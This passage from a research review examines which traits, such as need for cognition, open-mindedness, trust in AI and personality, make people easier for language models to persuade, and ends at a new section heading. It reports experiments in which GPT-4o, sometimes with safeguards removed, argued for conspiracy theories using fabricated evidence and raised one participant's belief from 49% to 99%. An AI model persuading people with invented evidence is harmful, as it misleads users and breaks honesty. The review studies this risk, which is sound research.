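This matters because some people tend to agree with any statement they are shown. Agreeing with the negative statements gives them a low score for need for cognition, and they might also agree readily with a chatbot. Agreeing with the positive statements gives them a high score, and they might also be quick to say that a conversation had changed their opinion. A habit of agreeing could therefore produce both results even if enjoying thought had no effect on persuasion. Researchers can mostly avoid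 this problem by combining equal numbers of positive and negative statements into one score.

Finally, of the 2,644 people who registered for Talk2AI, only 814 completed all four conversations and 770 passed the quality checks. Participants had to debate for ten turns each week and write at least 50 words before and after, so many people who dislike mental effort presumably left. Those who stayed may be unusual in other ways too.

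The classic theory could also explain the conflicting results. It predicts that need for cognition reduces persuasion when arguments are weak and increases it when they are strong, so both results would fit if the arguments were weak in Jones and colleagues' experiments and strong in Talk2AI. But neither team varied the strength of the arguments, and Talk2AI's measure of persuasion is too poor to show that need for cognition increased persuasion in that study.

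### Can models persuade only susceptible people?

The title of the Talk2AI analysis claims that models can persuade *only* susceptible people, which is a much stronger claim than that some people are easier to persuade. To support it, researchers would have to show that everyone else moves little or no further than a control group. Talk2AI had no control group, and its models had no assigned position to argue for.

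Its results don't show a clear division between susceptible people and the rest either. The random forest predicted reported opinion change from traits, demographics and features of the conversations. It explained 34% of the variation, with a typical error of about 25 points on a 100-point scale. That is much better than guessing, but far too inaccurate to label individuals as immune.

In the regression, the measured characteristics explained 17% of the variation in how much change people reported. Giving each person their own baseline raised this to 55%. People therefore differed quite consistently, for reasons that the measured characteristics mostly did not explain. One reason could be that some people habitually choose higher numbers on a slider.

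Better-controlled experiments contradict the title. In Costello and colleagues' conspiracy experiments, the least affected subgroup still moved by an estimated 6.6 points. Talk2AI has public transcripts and is a useful source of hypotheses about who *feels* influenced by a chatbot, but it provides little evidence about who changes their mind.

### Following wrong answers

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, studied the slightly different problem of whether people accept wrong answers when they ask an AI for help. They call adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny "cognitive surrender." Their puzzles came from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has a tempting answer that a little work shows to be wrong.

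In the first experiment, 121 people worked on seven puzzles alone and 238 could consult GPT-4o. For each puzzle, the researchers randomly set the AI to give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. People with access consulted it on a little over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its right answers 93% of the time and its wrong ones 80% of the time. Overall, people with access solved 71% of the puzzles when the AI was set to give the right answer and 32% when it was set to give the wrong one, compared with 46% for people working alone.

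Participants higher in need for cognition were more likely to answer correctly when the AI was wrong. Each additional standard deviation raised their odds of a correct answer by 86%, which would lift someone with a 30% chance to about 44%. This seems to have happened largely because they consulted the AI less often, with odds 35% lower per standard deviation. Once they had consulted it, they were not reliably less likely to accept its answer (p = 0.41).

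People who don't ask the AI miss its right answers as well as its wrong ones, so avoiding it doesn't show discernment. The result about accepting answers is imprecise. The estimate was 26% lower odds per SD, with a confidence interval from 64% lower to 51% higher. People who enjoy puzzles may also have consulted the AI mainly when they were stuck and least able to spot a mistake.

Fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, had a clearer effect. Each standard deviation increase in it lowered the odds of following a wrong answer by 77%. No two trait measures had a correlation stronger than 0.19, so intelligence and need for cognition were almost unrelated in this sample. Need for cognition may lead people to try a problem themselves, while intelligence helps them notice that the AI is wrong.

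Shaw and Nave report that people lower in need for cognition surrendered more across their three experiments, with 1,372 participants. But participants answered the trait scales after the puzzles, so struggling with the puzzles could have affected their scores.

### Does thinking style change which arguments work?

A related possibility is that people who like careful reasoning respond to logical arguments, while those who trust their intuition respond to stories and emotion. *Durable attitude change using active processing* (Sheen, 2025) tested this with a GPT-3.5 chatbot that argued for letting people buy and sell kidneys. The 632 American participants either wrote a paragraph about their own view or talked with a chatbot that used one of four kinds of argument. Two kinds were meant to be rational (appeals to overall welfare or to moral duty) and two intuitive (emotion or stories).

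All four moved opinions in the short term. Decision-making style, which Sheen measured with a questionnaire on rational and intuitive approaches, made no detectable difference to how persuasive they were. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly found that tailoring messages to individuals adds little. But the questionnaire measures how people like to make decisions, not whether they enjoy thinking, so it isn't a direct test of need for cognition. The sample was also fairly small. About 500 people talked with the chatbot, and by the earlier formula, a comparison of rational with intuitive arguments could reliably detect only a moderation of about 5 points or more per SD on a 100-point scale.

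### When the trait should protect people

What matters for protection is how often false claims look like strong arguments. Take the two invented people from the first table, and suppose that they treat each claim according to how strong it looks after they have thought about it. The person high in need for cognition moves 12 points for a claim that looks strong and 2 for one that looks weak, while the other person moves 8 and 6. If *f* is the share of false claims that look strong, the average movement toward a false claim is:

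movement = *f* × (movement for strong-looking claims) + (1 − *f*) × (movement for weak-looking claims)

| Share of false claims that look strong | Movement, low need for cognition | Movement, high need for cognition |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6.4 | 4.0 |
| 50% | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| 80% | 7.6 | 10.0 |

With these numbers, need for cognition protects people only when fewer than half of the false claims look strong. When more than half do, people who think harder believe more falsehoods.

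The studies in which need for cognition appeared protective used puzzles, where we would expect it to help because people can find the mistake by thinking. One of Jones and colleagues' questions concerns a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day and fills its jar on day 10. Simple arithmetic contradicts the claim that the jar was half full on day 5, and GPT-4.5 abandoned that claim 54% of the time when arguing for it. The Cognitive Reflection Test uses similar puzzles.

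Other claims give a careful reader much less to check. Another question is whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if it were the same size. When the model argued for the right answer, it repeatedly got the scaled height of Mount Everest wrong, in one case giving 0.15 millimetres when the true figure is about 0.04. A careful reader who knows the height of Everest and the width of the Earth can catch this, but to anyone else the false figure looks like good evidence. Political conversations with language models are full of claims that take this kind of knowledge to check, and people in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues were poor at telling which were inaccurate.

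Jones and colleagues' data could be used for a first test. Their 30 questions include ten on logic and probability, which people can often work out for themselves, and five on general facts, which people mostly can't work out. Need for cognition should reduce switching to wrong answers more on the logic and probability questions than on the factual ones, although five factual questions may be too few to show a difference.

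These experiments may also underestimate how much the trait helps in ordinary life. Jones and colleagues told participants not to consult outside sources and excluded those who admitted doing so. Outside the experiment, people who enjoy effortful thinking can look up a claim, such as the height of Everest, and may be more likely than others to do so.

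## Testing open-mindedness

Actively open-minded thinking (AOT) is a willingness to seek out and follow evidence against one's own view. People who enjoy hard thinking don't necessarily have this trait, because they can put a lot of thought into defending what they already believe. In an experiment where GPT-4 used facts to argue against a conspiracy theory, people high in AOT lost more of their belief in it. Nobody seems to have tested how such people respond when a model argues for something false, and there are good reasons to expect either more resistance or less.

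### What the questionnaires measure

Jonathan Baron, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, named the trait actively open-minded thinking (AOT) in the 1980s. He treats AOT as a set of standards for good thinking, and the questionnaires measure how far people accept them. Baron (2021) describes two main ways to fall short. One is to accept myside bias, searching for and interpreting evidence in ways that favour a conclusion one already leans toward. The other is intolerance of uncertainty, which often shows up as overconfidence. *Development and initial validation of a situational judgment test* adds a third aspect, how much people search before making up their minds.

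Baron's current scale has 11 statements, which people rate on five points from "completely disagree" to "completely agree". Agreeing that people should look for reasons why they might be wrong raises the score, while agreeing that changing your mind is a sign of weakness lowers it. All the statements concern how people *should* think, so someone could agree with these standards without following any of them. According to UBC Sauder's *Actively Open-Minded Thinking Beliefs (AOT)*, the scale is "not a measure of thinking itself".

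Keith Stanovich and Richard West published the first widely used AOT scale in 1997. Their broader idea of the trait included reflecting instead of acting on impulse, wanting good reasons for one's actions, and putting off a conclusion while the evidence is mixed. In *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement*, Stanovich and Toplak (2023) write that the scale grew to 41 items by 2007, partly because it borrowed from questionnaires on dogmatism and personality. They now recommend a 13-item version with a reliability of 0.84. By the earlier formula, a study that uses this version needs about a fifth more participants than one with a perfectly reliable scale.

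### The dispute over the word "belief"

In 1999, Stanovich and colleagues added nine items on whether people should revise their beliefs in response to evidence. Other researchers later built short scales in which at least half of the items were of this kind. AOT scores on these short scales had correlations of around −0.6 to −0.7 with being religious, which, taken at face value, would make religious faith and closed-mindedness almost the same thing. The correlation was only −0.25 to −0.40 in the longer scales that Stanovich and Toplak used.

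Stanovich and Toplak think the wording was to blame. When asked whether people should revise their beliefs, a secular person may think of something easy to give up, such as a preference for one supermarket's deli counter, while a religious person may think of their belief in God. They suspect that many secular people would be less keen to agree if asked to revise their belief that they had been right to vote against Donald Trump. They admit that they didn't notice the problem when they wrote the items, perhaps because they were all secular themselves.

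Results from Pennycook (2019) support this explanation. When the items said "opinions" instead of "beliefs", the correlation between AOT and religious belief weakened from −0.42 to −0.20. The correlation with belief in conspiracy theories, which matters more here, hardly changed (−0.20 with the old wording and −0.25 with the new). Baron's current scale still has two items about loyalty to "beliefs".

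Some overlap with politics remains even in the 13-item scale, which avoids the word. Stanovich and Toplak, in *Trust and Contested Beliefs*, report a correlation of 0.36 between AOT and liberal ideology. If a chatbot argues that the 2020 election was fair, liberals may find it easier to agree, and AOT could then wrongly seem to make people more persuadable. To avoid this, researchers can let the persuasion effect vary with ideology as well as with AOT, and include both claims that appeal to the left and claims that appeal to the right.

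### Similar traits that predict different things

The personality trait of openness to experience covers curiosity, imagination and a taste for novelty. It overlaps with AOT, but *Evidence-based scientific thinking and decision-making in everyday life* found that AOT questionnaires grouped with those for intellectual humility, separately from general openness. Openness also has a less obvious relation to false beliefs, and *The usual suspects* notes that an imaginative person might be more attracted to strange or paranoid ideas. Stanovich and Toplak removed the openness items from their scale, partly because some measured enjoyment of puzzles and others gave higher scores to people with progressive views.

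Intellectual humility is the recognition that one's own views may be wrong. It sounds almost identical to actively open-minded thinking (AOT), but the two seem to relate differently to myside bias. The psychologist Shauna Bowes explains in PsyPost's *Greater intellectual humility is associated with less political myside bias* (2022) that people high in intellectual humility show less of this bias in politics. Stanovich and Toplak review several studies of AOT and find no such relationship, even though avoiding myside bias is nearly the definition of AOT. One possible reason is that people answer the questionnaire with easy cases in mind and behave differently when the evidence threatens something they care about.

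*Measuring Openness to Political Pluralism* reports only a modest correlation between receptiveness to opposing political views and actively open-minded thinking (AOT). Someone can listen politely to opponents without changing their mind. Low dogmatism is also distinct from AOT. *Populist attitudes and belief in conspiracy theories* cites work by Newton and colleagues that separates AOT from closed-minded thinking, and both from a preference for effortful or intuitive thinking. Results about these other traits are therefore only weak evidence about AOT.

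### Three predictions about persuasion

The exposure prediction is that open-minded people are easier to persuade of anything, because they are willing to hear a case and change their minds. The protection prediction is that they are harder to persuade of anything, because they have already considered the other side and distrust quick conclusions. The discernment prediction is that they are easier to persuade of true claims and harder to persuade of false ones, because they respond to the quality of the evidence.

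The table gives invented numbers for each prediction. They show how much the persuasion effect would change, in points on a 0 to 100 scale, for each additional standard deviation (SD) of AOT.

| Prediction | True claims | False claims | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Protection | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| Discernment | +2 | −2 | +4 |

As explained earlier, researchers need to test both true and false claims to tell these patterns apart.

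### More movement toward accurate corrections

*Just the facts*, the follow-up to the 2024 conspiracy study, provides the only direct evidence with a language model. GPT-4 tried to talk 1,297 people out of conspiracy beliefs, and the researchers varied the conversation across eight arms. In some, they told participants that the AI aimed to change their minds, or asked them to debate it. In others, the model offered facts without otherwise trying to persuade, or kept its explanations short. The conversations reduced belief in all but one arm. They had no effect when the model had to persuade people without presenting counterevidence.

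People higher in AOT showed larger effects. By the earlier formulas, a standard experiment with this many people, half of them controls, would need an estimate of at least about 2 points per SD for statistical significance. The comparison is loose because this study split people across eight arms, and the first significant estimate of a moderator often turns out to be too high. Still, 2 points per SD would mean that people 1 SD above average on AOT moved 4 points further than people 1 SD below, a large difference compared with the average effects of 12 to 17 points in these studies.

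This result is evidence against the protection prediction, at least for accurate corrections. It fits the exposure and discernment predictions equally well, because the model's arguments supported the truth.

The result could also have another explanation. People who score high on AOT have agreed that changing your mind is good, so they may *report* more change to live up to their own standard. The arm without counterevidence can test this. High scorers should have moved further in that arm too if they simply like to report changing their minds, but AOT should have made no difference there if they were responding to evidence.

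AOT may also be a proxy for weaker belief in conspiracies. In samples that Stanovich and Toplak recruited on Prolific, an online survey platform, AOT correlated negatively with belief in conspiracy theories (between −0.19 and −0.29). People high in AOT may therefore have had fewer other conspiracy beliefs to support the one being challenged. However, general belief in conspiracies didn't significantly reduce the effect in the 2024 study, which weakens this explanation.

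Research on climate change beliefs provides some evidence that open-minded people don't always follow accurate information. According to a summary by PoliSciData, a political science website, Dan Kahan and Jonathan Corbin found in 2016 that Americans high in AOT were *more* divided by party on whether humans are causing climate change than those low in it. If AOT made everyone follow the evidence, those high in it should have been less divided. However, Stanovich and Toplak describe a later study that found no significant effect of AOT on the party divide. Both studies measured what people already believed, not how they responded to an argument.

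### Telling good arguments from bad ones

Most support for the discernment prediction comes from research that didn't involve language models. In a Finnish study published in 2024, 1,325 adults rated 50 fallacious arguments about cannabis, euthanasia, genetically modified food, immigration and nuclear power. One argument against nuclear power was that splitting atoms is unnatural. People rated fallacies as better justified when they agreed with the conclusion (2.63 on a five-point scale) than when they disagreed (1.98).

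Actively open-minded thinking (AOT) and scientific reasoning skill were the best predictors of spotting the fallacies. Need for cognition didn't predict it once the researchers accounted for the other measures. People with higher AOT also gave lower ratings to fallacies on both sides, while people with higher need for cognition gave lower ratings only to fallacies that opposed their own view. This is what we would expect if people who enjoy thinking use it mainly to criticize opposing views, and is a good reason to measure the two traits separately.

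However, participants also saw 20 strong arguments, which the researchers used as fillers and left out of the analysis. Someone who gave every argument a low rating would therefore appear to be very good at detecting fallacies, so the results are consistent with both protection and discernment.

*Recognizing fallacies in deontological arguments* used a somewhat harder task, in which people had to identify the kind of fallacy in an argument. The arguments defended moral choices that make outcomes worse. People were generally bad at the task, but those who accepted the standards of AOT did better. Stanovich and West's early studies also found that AOT was moderately associated with skill at evaluating arguments, and the association remained after they adjusted for cognitive ability.

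Stanovich and Toplak's study of contested beliefs comes closest to measuring discernment, because its roughly 680 participants judged both true and false conspiracy theories. The false ones were old theories that years of investigation have not supported. Actively open-minded thinking (AOT) correlated at 0.36 with the ability to tell true theories from false ones, compared with 0.21 for liberal ideology.

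Most of this came from rejecting false theories. People high in AOT believed true theories slightly more, but the difference wasn't significant. AOT was the only trait in the study associated with less belief in false theories but not with less belief in true ones. People who tended to accept what the government says rejected both true and false theories, and people who suspected hidden forces behind events accepted both.

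People high in AOT were also more likely to reject false claims that suited their politics. Liberals were more likely than conservatives to believe that Donald Trump's campaign had staged the July 2024 attempt to assassinate him (a correlation of 0.34). People high in AOT were more likely to be liberal but less likely to believe this (−0.15).

These results are encouraging, but they concern beliefs people had formed over months or years, with time to read about a theory and hear it challenged. A chatbot can present a new theory, give evidence for it and answer objections within ten minutes.

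### When a model argues for a conspiracy theory

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how people respond to false claims from a language model. It is an expanded version of the paper mentioned in the section on identity. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. They rated their belief in it from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation in which a model argued for or against it.

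The table shows the average movement in the direction the model argued for in the first two experiments, whose instructions allowed the model to lie. The first used a version of GPT-4o with almost all its safeguards removed, and the second used the ordinary version.

| Model | Participants | Movement when arguing for the theory | Movement when arguing against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 1,092 | 13.6 | 12.1 |
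| Standard GPT-4o | 814 | 11.9 | 12.9 |

Neither difference between the two directions was statistically significant. About 91% of the theories were false according to an automated fact-checker, so the model was about as good at spreading false beliefs as at correcting them. The fourth experiment used four newer models. One of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote conspiracy theories, but the others complied and were persuasive in both directions. (In the third experiment, telling GPT-4o to use only accurate claims made it much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories.)

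Participants don't seem to have noticed when the evidence was worse. In the second experiment, 23% of the standard model's claims were plainly false when it argued for a theory, compared with 4.5% when it argued against one. Yet participants rated its arguments *for* theories as stronger and more informative.

Some people could be discerning even though the averages are equal. Suppose discernment averages zero and rises by 4 points per SD of AOT, as in the last row of the table of predictions. People 1 SD above average in AOT would then move 4 points further toward the truth than toward falsehood, and people 1 SD below would do the opposite. The first experiment gives some sign that people differ. When the model argued against the theory, 16% of participants moved at least 40 points toward the model's position, compared with 7% when it argued for the theory. Perhaps a minority of people respond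 much more strongly to good evidence than to bad.

We don't know whether those people were high in AOT, because Costello and colleagues tested traits such as general belief in conspiracies, trust in AI and political ideology, but not AOT. In the first three experiments, people who believed more conspiracies in general responded less to arguments against a theory, relative to arguments for one. Since people high in AOT tend to believe fewer conspiracies, this slightly supports the discernment prediction. But the two traits are only weakly related, and the result may just mean that people accept arguments that fit what they already think.

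### Why following the evidence isn't enough

A person who follows evidence perfectly can still end up believing something false if the evidence is invented. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose that someone thinks a theory has a 50% chance of being true, and a chatbot tells them about a document that supports it. An honest chatbot would have an 80% chance of finding such a document if the theory were true and a 20% chance if it were false. A dishonest chatbot would always produce one. If the person thinks there is a probability *d* that the chatbot is dishonest, Bayes' rule gives:

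new belief = (0.8 + 0.2*d*) / (1 + *d*)

Someone who trusts the chatbot completely (*d* = 0) should now be 80% sure of the theory. Someone who thinks it is as likely to be dishonest as honest (*d* = 0.5) should be 60% sure, and someone certain that it is dishonest should stay at 50%.

The formula doesn't depend on whether the document exists, so a person who is equally suspicious of every claim will move just as far for an invented document as for a real one. An open-minded person applies the rule, and a closed-minded person stays at 50% regardless. Open-mindedness alone therefore increases movement in both cases, consistent with the exposure prediction, while general suspicion reduces it in both, consistent with the protection prediction.

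Discernment requires a person to be more suspicious of invented evidence than of real evidence. If *d* is 0.2 for a real document and 0.8 for an invented one, the person moves 20 points for the first and about 3 for the second. To do this, they need a way to tell the documents apart, such as knowing the subject, noticing that a claim is implausible or looking it up, and a willingness to revise their opinion doesn't give them one.

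One participant was 49% sure that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. After standard GPT-4o gave them fabricated evidence, they were 99% sure. In a second conversation, a model corrected the false claims, and their belief fell to 10%. We don't know the person's AOT score, but someone who always follows the latest evidence would behave like this.

AOT might help people judge a source's honesty by its style. Baron (2019) suggests that short statements contain cues to the thinking behind them, such as missing qualifiers and obvious overconfidence. One item on Baron's scale is that genuine experts are willing to admit uncertainty. People who believe this may distrust a human propagandist who never expresses doubt. But a language model can add "the evidence is mixed" to any argument when instructed to, and people high in AOT might then trust it more than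 others do.

People high in actively open-minded thinking (AOT) may also be more likely to look things up. In *The role of actively open-minded thinking* (2013), Haran, Ritov and Mellers asked people to estimate and predict uncertain quantities, and varied how much control they had over how much information they gathered first. AOT predicted accuracy because people high in it gathered more information. Need for cognition and grit did not predict accuracy. The researchers expect gathering more information to help only "to the extent that available information is predictive of future outcomes". If the only source is a chatbot instructed to mislead, asking it for more information produces more misleading claims.

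Looking up a model's individual claims won't always help either, because true statements can still mislead people by leaving out important context. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, arguments for a conspiracy theory still raised belief by 13.4 points in the first experiment and 9.7 in the second.

### An experiment that could decide

A decisive experiment would present the same group of people with true and false claims and measure how actively open-minded thinking (AOT) affects their movement toward each. Researchers could first measure participants' AOT with the 13-item scale, along with their ideology, need for cognition and general belief in conspiracies. A week or two later, a model would try to persuade each participant about a theory they were unsure of.

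The conspiracy theories tested should include some little-known true ones. In the experiments by Costello and colleagues, nearly all the theories were false, so arguing for the truth nearly always meant arguing against a conspiracy. People high in AOT could respond more to these arguments because they like sceptical arguments, whether or not they are correct. If the model argued for and against both true and false theories, researchers could separate a preference for the truth from a preference for scepticism. They would also need independent ratings of how strong the arguments were, because a model may argue better for true claims than for false ones.

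The experiment should have a control group that discusses something unrelated. Costello and colleagues left this out because control participants in earlier studies had barely changed their beliefs. That is reasonable for estimating averages but riskier for comparing discernment between people. Suppose people high in AOT become 1 point more sceptical of a false theory just from rating it twice. This would add 1 point to their apparent movement when the model argues against the theory and subtract 1 point when it argues for it, so their discernment would seem 2 points higher than it is.

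By the formulas given earlier, a study would need about 3,700 people to detect the 4-point rise in discernment in the table of predictions, if each person discussed one theory and half were controls. Costello and colleagues recruited slightly more than that. Detecting a 2-point rise would require about 15,000 people.

Researchers could also let a random half of participants search the web during the conversation. If AOT works by leading people to check claims, it should improve discernment mainly in the group that can search. If it improves discernment just as much in the group that can't, people high in AOT must be noticing something in the arguments. If people high in AOT move further toward false claims even when they can check them, their open-mindedness is making them easier to mislead.

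## Testing trust in AI, personality and age

People who trust AI more seem to be easier for a language model to persuade. Several studies suggest this, whereas most findings about personality and age come from only one study or conflict with those of another. But trust makes only a moderate difference, and people with almost no trust in AI still changed their minds. The better evidence comes from studies in which models argued for accurate claims, so low trust may make people as resistant to being corrected as to being misled.

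### What trust questionnaires measure

Researchers measure trust in AI in several ways. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) asked people a single question about how much they trust chatbots like ChatGPT to give reliable information. For Talk2AI, Carrillo and colleagues used eight statements about how far people trust language models, rely on them and feel comfortable with them. Liu and colleagues used eleven statements in *The persuasive power of large language models*, the experiment that presented one model as either American or Chinese. They separated functionality trust, the belief that a system is competent and useful, from human-like trust, the belief that it is honest and means well.

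Someone can have one kind of trust without the other. They might expect a chatbot to know a lot about tax law but suspect that the company behind it wants to sell them something. The two kinds may even have opposite effects. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) reports on conversations that changed people's confidence in experts. Emotional trust in the chatbot and trust in its competence predicted that change in opposite directions (standardised coefficients of −0.20 and 0.20), so a single trust score might have shown no relationship. Liu and colleagues found a similar split among people who discussed government surveillance with the supposedly Chinese model. Functionality trust predicted more attitude change and human-like trust predicted less. But the split appeared in only one of their four groups, and the coefficients of two closely related scores can easily have opposite signs when both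 scores are in the same regression.

Trust in AI is an opinion about a source, so experience can change it more easily than it changes a personality trait. In a small sample separate from their main experiments, Costello and colleagues had a model argue with 101 conspiracy believers, whose trust in AI was about 0.45 standard deviations (SD) higher afterward. There was no control group, but if the rise is real, losing one argument to a chatbot might make a person easier to persuade in the next. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, reliance on a model tended to start high and fell when feedback showed that the model was wrong. A trust score therefore reflects someone's view of AI at the time of the survey, and a list of vulnerable people based on it could soon be out of date.

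### Trusting people changed their minds more

In the 2024 conspiracy experiments, Costello and colleagues found that only trust in generative AI and trust in institutions consistently affected how much the model persuaded people. The model reduced belief more among people with more of either kind of trust.

The result for trust in AI is more convincing than the one for trust in institutions, because participants answered the questions about AI before the conversation. They answered the questions about institutions afterwards, and only in the second experiment. Someone who has just accepted that the government didn't let the 9/11 attacks happen may well trust the government more as a result.

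Among people with minimal trust in AI, the estimated reduction in belief ranged from 6.7 to 13.6 points, with a median of 9.8. The median is about 30% below the average effect across the two experiments. These figures, like the study's other subgroup figures, come from the data before correction. Low trust seems to have reduced the effect of the model's arguments but did not eliminate it.

The researchers measured actively open-minded thinking (AOT) in the first experiment but don't report it among the consistent moderators. This is only weak evidence against the result in *Just the facts*, where people high in AOT moved further, because by the earlier formula, an experiment of this size could reliably detect only a moderation of about 4 points per SD or larger.

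In Talk2AI, trust in language models was the strongest predictor of how much people said a conversation had changed their opinion, and the strongest positive predictor of how human the conversation felt. People who like chatbots may give high ratings on almost any question about talking with one, which would produce both results. Because Talk2AI relied on self-reports and had no control group, it adds little to the evidence from the conspiracy experiments.

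Trust in AI was also the most important moderator in the Canadian election experiment described earlier, but that ranking doesn't show whether trust made people easier or harder to persuade. Fan and colleagues tested an AI's persuasiveness in realistic scenarios and found that self-reported trust in AI didn't predict the outcome (a standardised coefficient of 0.04, p = 0.62). The evidence for trust is stronger than for most traits, but trust may not matter in every setting.

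### A warning about political bias

These results are correlations. Experiments that change how people see the source are a better test of whether trust causes persuasion.

DiGiuseppe and Robison recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six economic misconceptions, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Each person discussed one of them with ChatGPT (running GPT-4.1), which had instructions to argue for the consensus among academic economists without making up evidence. Before the conversation, the researchers randomly assigned people to see one of four things:

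- a blank waiting screen
- a general caution that AI systems can be biased
- a warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the party the person opposed
- the same warning, plus facts about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that suggested sympathy for the opposing party

In the last group, Republicans read about Altman's donations to Democrats and saw a photo of him with Nancy Pelosi. Democrats read about a $1 million donation to Donald Trump's inaugural fund and saw a photo of Altman with Trump. The facts and photos were real.

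Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 points after the shorter partisan warning and by 0.86 after the longer one, so the shorter warning reduced persuasion by 23% and the longer one by 28% (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%). The share of people who completely reversed their view dropped from 34.4% with no warning to 22.1% with the longer partisan warning. The general caution made almost no difference.

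The true reduction may be a little larger. Everyone began with at least moderate agreement, and no group had a neutral conversation for comparison, so some of the fall in agreement probably comes from people answering differently the second time. If agreement would have fallen by 0.20 points in every group without any persuasion, the longer warning reduced the persuasion effect from 1.00 to 0.66, or by 34%.

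The longer warning lowered people's general trust in AI chatbots by only 0.10 SD. It may have worked mainly by changing how they saw this model on this subject, which a general trust scale would mostly miss. People's prior trust in AI and the strength of their party attachment made no detectable difference to how well the warnings worked. These analyses concern only the warnings' effect, so we can't tell from them whether weak partisans or people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade.

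In the experiment with the American and Chinese labels, by contrast, the Chinese label lowered human-like trust by about a quarter of an SD and left functionality trust unchanged, but attitudes moved about as far under either label. This is possibly because the introduction praised the model's technology and gave people no reason to expect bias on the topic they discussed.

The labels could still have had a moderate effect. Liu and colleagues tested whether the difference between the labels was small enough to ignore, and a rough calculation from their published statistics suggests that their threshold was about 5 points. The average attitude change was about 10 points, so a 28% reduction, as in the political-bias experiment, would be about 3 points, which their test couldn't rule out.

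### Arguing back

People may also respond differently to an AI because they think it can't change its mind. Tomaino's *From People to Prompts* (2026) describes experiments, run with S. Jung, in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking with an AI and others with another participant, but a language model wrote all the replies. Those who believed they were talking with an AI argued back less and moved further toward its position.

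In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than humans. Many said it couldn't hold a real opinion or that its position was fixed in advance. Tomaino concludes that people see little point in arguing with AI. This explanation doesn't require trust, since someone could distrust a chatbot, not bother to object, and still be persuaded.

Tomaino's summary gives no effect sizes, and other evidence suggests that the difference may be small. Models still reduced conspiracy beliefs when participants thought they were talking with a human expert. In the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, 53% of the people with a human adviser thought it was an AI. Advisers changed about half of final answers whether people thought the adviser was human (51%) or not (47%). However, the researchers didn't randomly assign those beliefs, and the questions had right answers.

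In these experiments, more arguing went with less persuasion. The longer political-bias warning made people write and argue more, and their views moved less. Tomaino's participants argued less with a partner they believed was an AI, and their views moved more. The Chinese label changed neither arguing nor persuasion. Arguing back may protect people by making them produce reasons for their own view, but people who aren't convinced would also argue more. Researchers could separate these explanations by telling a random half of participants to object to every claim.

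### Does low trust block accurate claims too?

Low trust seems to keep people from accepting accurate claims. In the conspiracy experiments, the model nearly always argued for the truth, so less trusting people kept more of their false beliefs. The political-bias warning made people less likely to accept the economists' consensus, which isn't always right but is usually better supported than the misconceptions.

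The evidence that low trust protects people from false or harmful advice is weaker. It comes mainly from the *AI Watchdog* experiment, which measured trust only after the chatbot had tried to steer people. Taken at face value, these results suggest that low trust makes people more resistant to all claims, but no better at telling good claims from bad ones.

Whether uniform distrust helps depends on how often the model argues for something true. If *t* is the share of its claims that are true and *m* is how far a person moves toward each claim on average, then:

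net movement toward the truth = *t* × *m* − (1 − *t*) × *m* = (2*t* − 1) × *m*

Suppose a trusting person moves 10 points toward each claim and a distrustful one moves 28% less, or 7.2 points. If 90% of the claims are true, the trusting person gains an average of 8 points of accuracy per claim and the distrustful one gains 5.8. If only 20% are true, the trusting person loses 6 points and the distrustful one loses 4.3. Distrust helps only when more than half of the claims are false. If moving toward a falsehood does three times as much harm as moving toward a truth does good, distrust helps when more than a quarter of the claims are false.

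In experiments by Jones and colleagues, people needed feedback to trust accurate models and distrust inaccurate ones.

Researchers could test whether warnings improve discernment by repeating the political-bias experiment but having the model argue for the economists' view with half of the participants and for the misconception with the other half.

### Personality

Psychologists often describe personality with five broad traits, the Big Five: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (or its opposite, emotional stability). Nai, Schemeil and Valli (2023), in *A Persuadable Type?*, used older research to predict how each trait would affect persuasion. They expected agreeable people to be easier to persuade because they like to accommodate others, extraverts to resist because disagreement bothers them less, and conscientious people to resist because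 they are cautious.

They tested this in 2018 with 1,199 Americans, who gave their opinions on free trade and on slowing the economy to limit climate change. Participants then read a counterargument attributed to a bipartisan expert report and gave their opinions again. The table compares the results with those of Talk2AI for three of the traits.

| Trait | Prediction | Change after reading a counterargument | Self-reported change in Talk2AI |
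|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | Easier to persuade | Harder to persuade | More change |
| Extraversion | Harder to persuade | Easier to persuade | More change |
| Conscientiousness | Harder to persuade | Harder to persuade | Not among the traits linked to change |

The 2018 data supported only the prediction about conscientiousness. People high in narcissism or psychopathy were, if anything, easier to persuade, although the researchers had also expected them to resist.

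That experiment had no control group, and Nai and colleagues left out the 8% to 9% of answers that moved away from the counterargument. People who answer carelessly will move in both directions by chance, so counting only their moves toward the counterargument makes carelessness look like persuasion. This could explain the result for psychopathy, because most people score low on it and random answers would produce a higher score.

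The two studies have conflicting results on agreeableness, perhaps because of how they measured change. An agreeable person may politely say that a conversation influenced them even if their opinion stayed the same. In *Personalized to Persuade*, agreeable and conscientious people reported more of both kinds of trust, so agreeableness may also be associated with trust.

Both studies suggest that extraverts are easier to persuade, but one didn't involve a language model and the other didn't measure opinions before and after. Talk2AI also measured all five traits with only ten questions, so each score is unreliable. At present, none of the Big Five traits can be relied on to predict who will resist a language model.

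### Age, education and experience with AI

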